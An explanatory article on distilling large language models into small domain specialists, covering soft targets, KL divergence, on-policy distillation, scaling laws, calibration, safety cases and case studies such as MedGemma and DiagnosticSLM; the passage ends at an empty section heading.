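# Distilling large language models into small domain specialists, and whether narrow models are safer

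## What distillation, narrowness and a safety case mean

Knowledge distillation is a method of making a small AI model that behaves like a large one. Engineers train the small model, called the student, on the outputs of the large one, called the teacher, until it reproduces much of the teacher's behaviour but costs far less to run. Developers now use the method widely on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it released six smaller models distilled from R1 on the same day. Some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 teacher-written examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

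A developer can also limit distillation to one subject, such as medicine or customer support. This produces a specialist, a model built for one domain, rather than a generalist, which is built for many. Researchers disagree about whether specialists are safer, partly over the evidence and partly because the terms are ambiguous. "Narrow" can refer to several different properties of a model, and "safe" means little without a specified use.

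### From raw scores to probabilities

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and every model has a fixed list of them. MedGemma, the family of medical models described in Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), has a list of 262,000. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, known as a logit, for each token on the list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

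$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole list. Taking exponentials makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. If the list held only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials would be 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

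Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so a reader can't tell from the probabilities whether all the scores were low. The probabilities also add up to 1 however strange the question is, and no entry stands for "none of these". A model declines to answer by producing words such as "I don't know", which need high scores like any other words. The 67% is the probability that a particular token comes next, not the probability that the finished answer is true.

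### Parameters, pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network computes the scores. It consists of layers of simple, connected processing units, and each connection has a strength, or weight. The weights make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. MedGemma 4B has about four billion and MedGemma 27B about 27 billion.

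During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. For a language model, this mostly means learning to predict the next token of existing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model that contains a broad range of information. Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended purpose, often by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more selective dataset. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

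A model is different from the system that uses it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Some systems include a filter that blocks certain questions or answers, which changes what users can get from the system without changing the model's weights.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A model is narrow in training if it has seen little outside one domain, and narrow in ability if it performs badly on most things outside that domain. An operator can also make a model narrow by permission, using instructions, filters or refusal training to stop it from answering questions it otherwise could.

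The software of a self-driving car may well be narrow in both training and ability, since it doesn't need a large and varied body of text. Language models are seldom narrow in both. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that developers typically make domain-specific models by fine-tuning general ones, with some notable exceptions. Only the last stage of training is then narrow, and the model may retain what it learned during pretraining. Testing is needed to find out whether it does. Michaud and colleagues made small models specialised in Python code but acknowledge that they did not test them on anything else, so their experiment leaves open whether the models were narrow in ability.

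MedGemma is a medical model whose loss of general ability has been measured. To make the 27-billion-parameter text version, Google started from its general model Gemma 3 and reused that model's post-training recipe, adding medical material. This material was a large teacher model's responses and logits for roughly 200,000 existing medical questions and about as many new ones that the teacher had generated from examples. The finished model scored 60.2% on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, against 67.5% for Gemma 3 at the same size. On Global MMLU Lite, another general test, it scored 74.5% against Gemma 3's 75.1%. Google considers the small size of these losses a merit, and it is one for developers who want the model to follow varied instructions, but it is a problem for anyone relying on a medical model being unable to do other things.

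Suppose a hospital puts this model into an application that accepts only clinical questions. The assistant is narrow only in what it is permitted to answer. Its pretraining was general and its abilities still are, so a user who gets past the filter can reach nearly everything Gemma 3 can do. The successor model is also built on a general model, Gemma 4. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* tells developers to use it alongside clinical oversight and validation, but this condition on its use doesn't limit what the model can do.

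### Out-of-domain questions and hard questions

An out-of-domain question is one outside the subject the developers built the specialist for, as when a patient asks a medical assistant about income tax. The term describes only the question's subject, not the model's ability to answer it. The medical assistant could probably answer many tax questions correctly.

A question can also fall within the domain and still be too hard for the model. MedGemma 4B correctly answered 64.4% of the questions on MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder medical test, it scored 14.2% and the 27B version scored 25.7%. OpenAI's o3, a large general model, scored 54.6% on the same questions, so a model can answer many of them.

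These two kinds of question call for different precautions. Scoping, which means restricting a model to questions within a set domain, would deal with the tax question but not a difficult oncology question, which is the kind the assistant is meant to answer. For the oncology question, the model has to abstain, meaning decline to answer or admit that it does not know, and this requires some usable signal of its own reliability. The term "out of distribution" can mislead here. The *MedGemma Technical Report* applies it to MedXpertQA, whose questions are all medical, to mean that the data was not used at any stage of development.

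### Calibration and the overconfidence gap

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. Suppose a medical assistant gives ten answers, each at 90% confidence, and six are right. Its mean confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, a difference of 30 percentage points. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the overconfidence gap. The four wrong answers are confident errors, which are the most likely to do damage because nothing prompts the reader to check them.

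The gap between confidence and accuracy can be larger in real models. Zhang and colleagues instructed models to end each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85" and compared these figures with the results. On a set of science questions, the stated confidence of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, averaged 89.7%, but it answered 31.0% correctly, a gap of 58.7 points. On tasks that required software tools, its confidence averaged 97.1% and its accuracy was 64.7%. Researchers can also calculate confidence from a model's token probabilities, which may give a different figure.

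Because the gap is an average, it can hide errors that cancel out. For example, if a model gives five answers at 100% confidence and five at 20%, and gets three right in each group, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 60%. The gap is zero, even though confidence is off by 40 points in both groups. Researchers therefore also report the expected calibration error, which they calculate by sorting answers into bands by confidence and averaging the size of the mismatch in each band, regardless of direction. Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error on the science questions was 0.587, the same as its gap, which can only happen if no band was underconfident.

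Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A model that is right 31% of the time and reports 31% confidence is perfectly calibrated. It would be too inaccurate for most hospitals, but users would know from its low confidence to check its answers.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and aviation, the car industry and others have since adopted it. They quote a definition from British defence practice that requires the system to be "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". The developer bears the burden of proof. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until someone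 has argued convincingly that it is not. They also insist that the argument address outcomes, so a developer must show that the system is safe enough, not just that it was tested with the best available techniques.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in a safety case as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is material, such as test results, that establishes trustworthy facts, and the argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

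A hospital might want its medical assistant to help pharmacists check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The safety case might claim that pharmacists using the assistant will approve no more dangerous combinations than they do now. The evidence could be a test on several thousand past prescriptions and the records of a supervised trial. The case also needs an argument that future prescriptions will resemble past ones and that pharmacists will notice the errors the assistant still makes. The stated use is pharmacists using this version of the assistant in this hospital. If the hospital opens the same assistant to patients at home, the case no longer holds, even though the model's weights are the same.

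AI models fit this scheme awkwardly. An aircraft control system follows a specification, and engineers can work through its possible failures in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a large AI model can do only after training it, and that an outside supplier may update the model without the operator's consent. An operator can avoid the second problem by running a fixed copy of a model on its own machines, which Google lists among the reasons to choose MedGemma. But this advantage comes from having the weights, so a generalist model with downloadable weights offers it too.

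Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues object that existing proposals for advanced AI focus on the moment of deployment, whereas a proper safety case starts with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Much of the work they review consists of "sketches" and "templates".

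The phrase "the safety case for narrow models" uses the term loosely. So far it refers to a general argument that specialists tend to be safer, not to a completed case for a deployed system, with its own claim, evidence and stated use. Such a case is possible in principle. Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may suit advanced narrow-purpose systems in high-risk domains, and developers of autonomous vehicles already use them.

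Buhl and colleagues also describe two types of argument that correspond roughly to the positions people take on specialists. An inability argument is that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. A safeguards argument is that the system has dangerous capabilities but effective protections are in place. Supporters of narrow models argue that a specialist is safer because it can do less, is easier to check and may decline questions outside its domain. Supporters of broad models with safeguards argue that a specialist guesses just as confidently as a generalist and lacks the breadth to recognise unfamiliar questions.

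## How a large model's behaviour is transferred to a small one

Training one model on another's outputs is older than language models. Engineers can often improve accuracy by training many models separately and averaging their predictions, but running the whole group, known as an ensemble, for every user is slow and expensive. In 2006 Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a solution they called model compression. They used an ensemble to label a large amount of artificial data, so nobody had to supply the correct answers, and then trained a single smaller model to reproduce the ensemble's outputs.

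In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) generalised this method and named it distillation. They suspected that researchers had neglected the idea because they identified a model's knowledge with its parameter values, which a network of a different size can't copy. If the knowledge is instead the mapping from inputs to outputs, a smaller network can learn it from examples. Methods for language models differ mainly in where those examples come from and how developers measure the difference between the student and the teacher.

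### Soft targets and temperature

In ordinary training, each example is labelled with one correct answer, which is given a probability of 100%, and every other answer is given 0%. Distillation replaces this label with soft targets, the teacher's full set of probabilities over the possible answers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but many times less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Soft targets include this difference in probability, which is missing from the label "BMW".

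A good teacher is often so certain that its probabilities for wrong answers are too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the raw scores by a temperature, $T$, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary formula. Higher temperatures shrink the differences between scores, which makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a medical teacher model reads a description of symptoms and gives raw scores of 6 to migraine, 3 to tension headache and 0 to a broken wrist.

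| | Migraine | Tension headache | Broken wrist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Single correct label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft targets at $T=1$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Soft targets at $T=3$ | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

With the single label, a tension headache and a broken wrist count as equally wrong. The soft targets show that the tension headache is closer to the correct diagnosis, and over thousands of cases the student learns which conditions resemble each other.

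The targets at $T=3$ contain no more information than those at $T=1$, since both come from the same three scores, but they have a larger effect on training. Suppose a student scores migraine correctly but reverses the other two scores, giving 0 to tension headache and 3 to the wrist. Training adjusts each score in proportion to the difference between the student's probability and the teacher's. For tension headache, that difference is 4.5 percentage points at $T=1$ and 15.5 at $T=3$.

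During training, developers apply the same temperature to the student's scores as to the teacher's, then set it back to 1 afterwards. A student whose scores match the teacher's will then give 95%, 5% and almost 0%, so it won't give a broken wrist the 9% chance it had in the flattened targets.

### The combined loss

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. Hinton and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives high probability to the answers that have high probability in the target:

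$$H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

Here $a$ is the target and $b$ is the student's set of probabilities. When the correct answers are available, developers can train on both kinds of target at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,H\big(y,\,q^{(1)}\big) + \lambda\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)},\,q^{(T)}\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, with the temperature in brackets, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Raising the temperature weakens the adjustments from the soft targets by a factor of about $T^2$, so the formula multiplies the soft-target term by $T^2$ to compensate. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by weighting the correct labels much less than the soft targets. A small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and the correct labels push its remaining errors towards the right answer.

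"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training that also used the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the ordinary small network had none of the usual protections against memorising its training data.

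In a second test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student then misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because one parameter, the network's general tendency to answer "3", was too low. Once they raised it, the student misread only 14. It had learned the shape from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. This was a ten-way classifier, and the researchers chose the correction using the test set, but the result suggests that a specialist can still learn from its teacher about a subject left out of its training examples.

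The best temperature depends on the student's size. When the student had at least 300 units in each of its two layers, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well. When it had only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. High temperatures make the student match even the teacher's very low scores, which the teacher's training barely constrains and which may be mostly noise. A tiny network seems to do better when it isn't trained to match them.

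### Matching the teacher token by token

A language model chooses each token from thousands of options, so developers can apply the same loss at every position in a passage. Both models read the passage up to that position and compute probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After "Take the tablets with", a teacher might give 60% to "food" and 30% to "water", though the passage itself contains only one continuation. The loss for the passage is the sum of the losses at all its positions.

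This method, often called logit distillation, requires the teacher's probabilities, which a company that sells access to its model may not provide. In its simplest form, it also requires both models to use the same list of tokens, because otherwise their probabilities don't refer to the same tokens. The full soft targets can also take up a lot of space. With MedGemma's list of 262,000 tokens, they would come to 262 million numbers for a 1,000-token answer, so developers may keep only the largest probabilities at each position.

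The probabilities can also be a poor record of what the teacher has learned. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, Brown and Russell (2026) trained small students to answer multiple-choice questions. Their main student had 86 million parameters and could only choose among the options, not write text. The teacher, a general model with seven billion parameters, answered 45% of a set of algebra questions correctly. A probe, which is a small network that took the teacher's internal activity as input, answered 52% correctly. Brown and Russell attribute the difference to the teacher's final layer, which its developers trained to predict the next token of any text, not to choose among four or five answers.

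They then used the probe's probabilities as soft targets, with a temperature of 2 and a weight of 0.7, and the resulting students performed better than those trained on the teacher's own probabilities. The method requires access to the teacher's internal workings and correct answers to train the probe. A hospital with a downloadable teacher and a set of labelled cases could meet both conditions.

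### Training on text the teacher wrote

Developers can distil a language model without seeing any probabilities, by training the student on text the teacher writes. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this method for machine translation. The teacher translated every sentence in the training data, using a search procedure that compares several candidate translations and returns the highest-scoring one. The student then trained on these translations instead of the human ones.

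Translation quality was measured with BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine's translation and a human one. From English to German, a student without distillation scored 14.7 when it simply picked the most likely word each time. Training it to match the teacher word by word raised this to 15.4, and training it on the teacher's translations raised it to 18.9. The teacher scored 17.7 when it also picked the most likely word each time, and 19.5 with a slower search. The student had 84 million parameters to the teacher's 221 million, and ran about ten times as fast as the teacher using the slower search. From Thai to English, with far less data, the two distillation methods performed about equally well.

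Kim and Rush think the method works because a small model doesn't have to use parameters on every possible translation, only on those close to the teacher's most probable one. Their measurements fit this explanation. On average, the distilled English-German student gave 16.9% of its probability to a single translation of each sentence, compared with 0.9% for the student trained without distillation. The distilled student wrote better German, but it was much worse at predicting the human translations and represented less of the variety in how people translate.

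That narrowing comes partly from using only the teacher's top-scoring text. If developers instead sample the teacher's answers at random, the student sees each answer about as often as the teacher would give it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that with enough samples, this amounts to training on the teacher's full probabilities. One sample per question gives only a rough estimate of them.

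The method needs only text, so anyone who can query a model can distil it. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. They restricted the resulting model, Alpaca, to research use because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its outputs to develop competing models.

### Distilling written reasoning

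Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can include these steps in the student's training text. Suppose a child weighs 20 kg, the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 30 mg per millilitre. A training example with only the answer teaches the student to go straight from the question to "10 ml". An example with reasoning includes the steps 20 × 15 = 300 mg and 300 ÷ 30 = 10 ml. The student learns to write these steps before it answers, and each step is easier to predict from the previous one than the final answer is directly from the question.

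The method can make small models good at reasoning. Brown and Russell cite work from 2023 in which small models fine-tuned on teacher-written reasoning could outperform larger models given only a few worked examples in their prompts. Thinking Machines Lab trained an eight-billion-parameter student on 400,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student scored 60% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

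The score rose quickly over the first 50,000 to 100,000 questions, then only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so further gains required far more text. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that reaching 70% would take about two million questions. The student's size also matters. After training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1, a model with about seven billion parameters scored 55.5% on the same test, and one with about 14 billion scored 69.7%.

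This training rewards the student for reproducing the teacher's steps, whether or not they are valid. Thinking Machines Lab notes that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

When a student is too small to match its teacher exactly, developers have to decide which mismatches matter most. They usually measure the mismatch with KL divergence, which has two directions:

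$$\text{forward: } D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

As before, $p$ is the teacher and $q$ is the student. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Forward KL weights each mismatch by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL by the student's. Cross-entropy with soft targets equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so the token-by-token method above minimises forward KL.

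Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the teacher gives A a probability of 80% and B a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the student can't learn these probabilities and can only end up at one of two imperfect settings.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% B | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 99% A, 1% B | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Training on forward KL favours the even split. The concentrated student gives 1% to an answer that the teacher gives 20%, which adds 0.2 × ln(20) ≈ 0.60 to the loss, although A's term offsets some of it. To avoid such penalties, the student has to keep some probability on every answer the teacher might give.

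Reverse KL barely penalises the same neglect of B, because the formula weights the error by the student's own 1% probability. The even split scores worse because it gives half its probability to an answer that the teacher gives only a fifth. The student can therefore do well by choosing one answer that the teacher favours and ignoring the rest, a behaviour researchers call mode-seeking.

The better direction depends on which errors developers most want to avoid. A small student trained on forward KL may spread its probability so widely that it sometimes writes things the teacher almost never would. Brown and Russell mention an earlier method, MiniLLM, that uses reverse KL to stop students from overestimating unlikely tokens. But Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL made the student's text less varied and gave an unstable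 training signal where the teacher was uncertain. To address this, they add forward KL to the usual objective.

In medicine, answer B might be a rare but dangerous diagnosis. A student that has dropped that diagnosis will look more fluent and decisive than one that has kept it, but may be overconfident.

### How a student drifts

Training on the teacher's text has a weakness whichever measure developers use. The student learns to predict the next token in passages the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

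Suppose each token the student writes has a 1% chance of being one the teacher would never have written. A 200-token answer then has only a 13% chance of containing no such tokens. After the first one, the student is continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, so further mistakes become more likely. In the syrup calculation, a student that writes 20 × 15 = 350 has seen no examples of noticing and correcting this mistake, because its teacher never made it. This matters more in longer answers, so reasoning models are especially affected.

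Thinking Machines Lab compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The grandmaster plays excellent moves, but in positions that a beginner seldom reaches.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token of it. Agarwal and colleagues described the approach in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). In one of their experiments, both models had the same architecture and size, so the teacher's only advantage was extra training on school-level mathematics problems. Before distillation, the teacher solved 20.5% of the test problems and the student 14.4%. After distillation, the student outperformed its teacher, and training on the student's own text worked better than training on fixed text.

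In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the student answers a question, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the answer. For each token, the software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher gave it 2%, the difference is 3.2, which is a heavy penalty. If the teacher gave the token a higher probability than the student did, the difference is negative and counts as a reward. The average of these differences over the student's own writing is the reverse KL divergence. Training then makes the penalised tokens less likely and the rewarded ones more likely.

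The student now trains on situations that its own output produces, including those that follow its mistakes. It also gets far more feedback than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model typically receives one reward for a whole answer. In the syrup calculation, a single reward would mark the final number as wrong without identifying the step that caused the error.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. A four-billion-parameter student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning and hardly penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what came before. The score measures how likely the teacher was to write each token there, so it doesn't check whether a statement is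 true.

On-policy distillation appears to save a lot of computation. The Qwen3 developers started with a student that scored 55.0% on AIME'24. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines Lab used on-policy distillation to raise its own student from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 questions. It calculated that continuing to train on teacher-written text would have needed 9 to 30 times as much computation, with the lower figure applying when the text already exists. Both figures assume that two million questions would have been enough, which the company didn't test. It also ran the experiments on its own training service. The Qwen3 results are stronger evidence because they come from completed training runs.

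On-policy distillation can't easily teach what the student never writes. If a hospital's internal drug codes have almost no chance of appearing in the student's answers, the teacher can't reward them. Thinking Machines Lab therefore first trains the student on fixed text so that it can produce new words and facts, then uses on-policy distillation to select among the things it can already write.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

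Distillation uses computing power that developers could instead use to train the small model directly. Several companies, including Google and Apple, built better small models by using distillation in pretraining, but another group found that it produced worse ones. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) then ran a large controlled study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, to find out when distillation helps.

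They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In some runs they fixed the teacher and varied the student's size and training data, and in others they fixed the student and varied the teacher. The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which gave the best results, as Kim and Rush had also found for translation. They measured each student's cross-entropy on text it had not seen, which is lower when the student predicts real text better.

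The results fit this law, with errors of about 1% or less:

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c}\,\big(1+r^{1/f}\big)^{-kf}\,\big(a\,N_S^{-\alpha}+b\,D_S^{-\beta}\big)^{\gamma}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d\,\widetilde{L}_S}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. The ratio $r$ compares the teacher's loss with $\widetilde{L}_S$, the loss the same student would have reached through ordinary training. $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and the remaining symbols are constants the researchers fitted to their data. The law expresses the student's loss as the teacher's loss plus a gap. The last bracket makes the gap smaller when the student is larger or trains on more tokens. The teacher's size and training data don't appear separately, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

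Under the law, distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher either already exists or has other uses. Above the threshold, ordinary training does at least as well, because with enough text a model can learn everything its size allows without help. If developers have to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is always more efficient. Busbridge and colleagues remark that this shouldn't be surprising, since otherwise training a second model first would be more efficient than training directly on the data.

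A hospital that distils a downloadable model easily meets the second condition, and it probably has too little medical text to exceed the threshold. But the study covers pretraining on general text, and most specialist models start from a model that has already been pretrained. The study also measures how well the student predicts web text, so the law doesn't show how many clinical questions the student will answer correctly.

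### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

A better teacher improves the student only up to a point. Busbridge and colleagues found that past that point, students of a given size and training budget got worse as their teachers got better. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

The law shows how this happens. As the teacher's loss falls, the first term falls with it, but the factors in front of the last bracket grow, which widens the gap. In every case the researchers examined, the KL divergence between teacher and student rose as the teacher improved. A stronger teacher provides better targets, but they are harder for a small network to reproduce. At first the benefit of better targets outweighs the student's growing failure to match them, but eventually it doesn't.

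Busbridge and colleagues argue that the gap between teacher and student is a difference in learning capacity, rather than in size as researchers had often described it. Learning capacity also depends on how much text each model has trained on, so a fairly small teacher can be too strong for its student if it has trained for long enough. Larger students do best with stronger teachers, so developers need to match the teacher to the student rather than automatically choose the most capable one available.

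On-policy distillation seems to raise a similar problem. Thinking Machines Lab planned to use a 32-billion-parameter teacher for its eight-billion-parameter student, but used an eight-billion-parameter teacher from the same family because it worked slightly better. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for success. The teacher and student need compatible patterns of reasoning, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student has already met in training, not just a higher test score. In the experiments, teachers of 1.5 billion and seven billion parameters from one family were indistinguishable to the student.

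### Practice in 2026

Developers now commonly train the student on text the teacher wrote, then switch to on-policy distillation once the student can produce reasonable answers. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among recent models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or something close to it. Public tools have made the method available to smaller organisations. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* describes software for on-policy distillation from very large teachers. To save memory, the software can compare teacher and student on only a few tokens at each position. These are the teacher's most likely tokens for forward KL and the student's most likely tokens for reverse KL.

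The teacher no longer has to be a larger model. In June 2026 Thinking Machines Lab updated its published recipe to distil a post-trained nine-billion-parameter model into a base model of the same size and family. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. Zhang and colleagues describe versions in which the teacher copy receives the question along with a correct solution, an expert's demonstration or feedback on an earlier attempt, while the student copy receives only the question. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This improves accuracy, but it also trains the student to imitate the teacher's certainty, which depends on information the student won't have in use.

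Researchers are still working out when the teacher's scores help. Apple's *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* compared them with an estimate of the adjustment that would most increase the student's chance of success. The scores came closer to this ideal on the student's failed attempts than on its successful ones, where they tended to be noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, a paper summarised in the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026), found that scoring one token at a time was brittle on long tasks. A developer who distils a model to answer short customer questions is less likely to have this problem than one who wants it to work through a long medical record.

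## How a specialist model for one domain is built

Preparing the training data can be most of the work of building a specialist. *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation* (Kumar, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Japanese company Hitachi built DiagnosticSLM, a three-billion-parameter model that helps mechanics diagnose and repair cars. Among the steps for which the paper gives figures, rewriting web pages with a teacher model took 5,400 hours of graphics-processor time, and training the student took about 300.

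DiagnosticSLM's developers wanted a model that could run on customers' own machines, because general models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o run only in the cloud, which raises privacy concerns. They trained it on text generated by its teacher models, not on the teachers' output probabilities.

A mechanic might ask the finished model how to rinse battery acid out of an eye. The question is outside the model's domain, but it could easily come up in a garage. The developers' choices at each step affect whether the model answers and how well.

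### Setting the boundary

In a guide to distillation for public bodies, part of its *AI Insights* (2025) series, the UK Government Digital Service tells developers to begin by stating clearly which abilities the student should inherit, such as medical triage or contract classification. Hitachi defined its domain with eight topics that follow the certification exams for American mechanics, including brakes, engine repair and electrical systems.

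Both approaches describe the questions the model should answer, but developers also have to decide how it should handle the rest. The model could answer the question about battery acid, decline it or tell the mechanic to call a doctor. If they don't decide, the training data probably won't include examples of the right response, and the tests won't check for it.

The form of the output also affects whether a specialist can decline to answer. *LANTERN* (2025) describes a system that rates how well a person fits a job, using a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters. A classifier can only choose among its labels, so without another check it would rate even an unrelated input, such as a recipe. A language model can write that it doesn't know.

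### Choosing the student

Hitachi started from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B because training from scratch is often too expensive. Llama is a general model, so its pretraining text probably included first-aid advice.

A developer who starts from scratch can leave such text out but may not want to. *A Comprehensive Survey of Small Language Models* (2024) lists MindLLM, which has 1.3-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions, as a law and finance model trained from scratch. Its training data included the Pile, a large collection of English text on many subjects, so the model wasn't trained only on law and finance.

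Kumar and colleagues also tried two smaller students, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Both became less accurate on car questions after the domain training. The team suspects that the models were too small to learn the new material while keeping their general language ability, or that they fitted the training data too closely. Losing general ability would probably also make them worse at unfamiliar questions, but the team reports the loss only on car questions.

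### Collecting seed documents

The team used a larger model, Llama-3-70B, to extract search phrases such as "replace valve stem seals" from internal documents and technical manuals. An expert checked the phrases, and the team used them to search the web. The search returned 706,971 pages, containing about 403 million tokens.

Many of the pages had nothing to do with cars. Llama-3-70B labelled a random 20,000 of them as relevant or irrelevant, and the team trained a simple classifier on most of those labels. The classifier matched Llama's labels on 88.2% of the pages set aside for testing, and it rejected about half of the full collection. The team then compared the pages with descriptions of the eight topics, dropped accepted pages that weren't similar enough, and restored some rejected pages that were. This left 387,572 pages.

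A page about acid burns would probably fail these checks, which keeps first aid out of the new training material. The student can still answer first aid questions from what it learned in pretraining.

Developers who use an outside company's model at this stage may have to send it confidential documents. Hitachi avoided this by running Llama-3-70B on its own machines. *Model in Distress* (2026) describes a small model that detects distress in French public-transport reviews. The paper warns that its method may not suit private data because Google's Gemini produced the original annotations.

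### Generating text, questions and answers

A teacher model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, rewrote the selected pages, adding technical detail and removing irrelevant passages. The team instructed it to respond "NA" to text unrelated to cars, and left that text out. After the team also removed duplicates, the collection had shrunk from 257 million tokens to 206 million, despite the added detail. The student was therefore not trained on Gemma's refusals, although a well-scoped specialist should also decline off-topic material.

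GPT-4o then wrote about 20,000 practice tasks with answers. For each one, the software picked one of the eight topics and one of ten kinds of task, such as answering a multiple-choice question or summarising a passage. The prompt included three examples of that kind of task and an instruction to stay strictly within the automotive domain. A typical task might be to explain why a brake pedal feels spongy, with the answer that there is air in the hydraulic line.

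The team mixed these with the 52,000 general examples from Stanford's Alpaca project, so about 72% of the instruction examples were not restricted to cars. The general examples help the student follow varied instructions, but they also train it to answer questions on almost any subject. Of the choices made in the build, this one is probably the main reason the model answers the question about battery acid.

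### Filtering the examples

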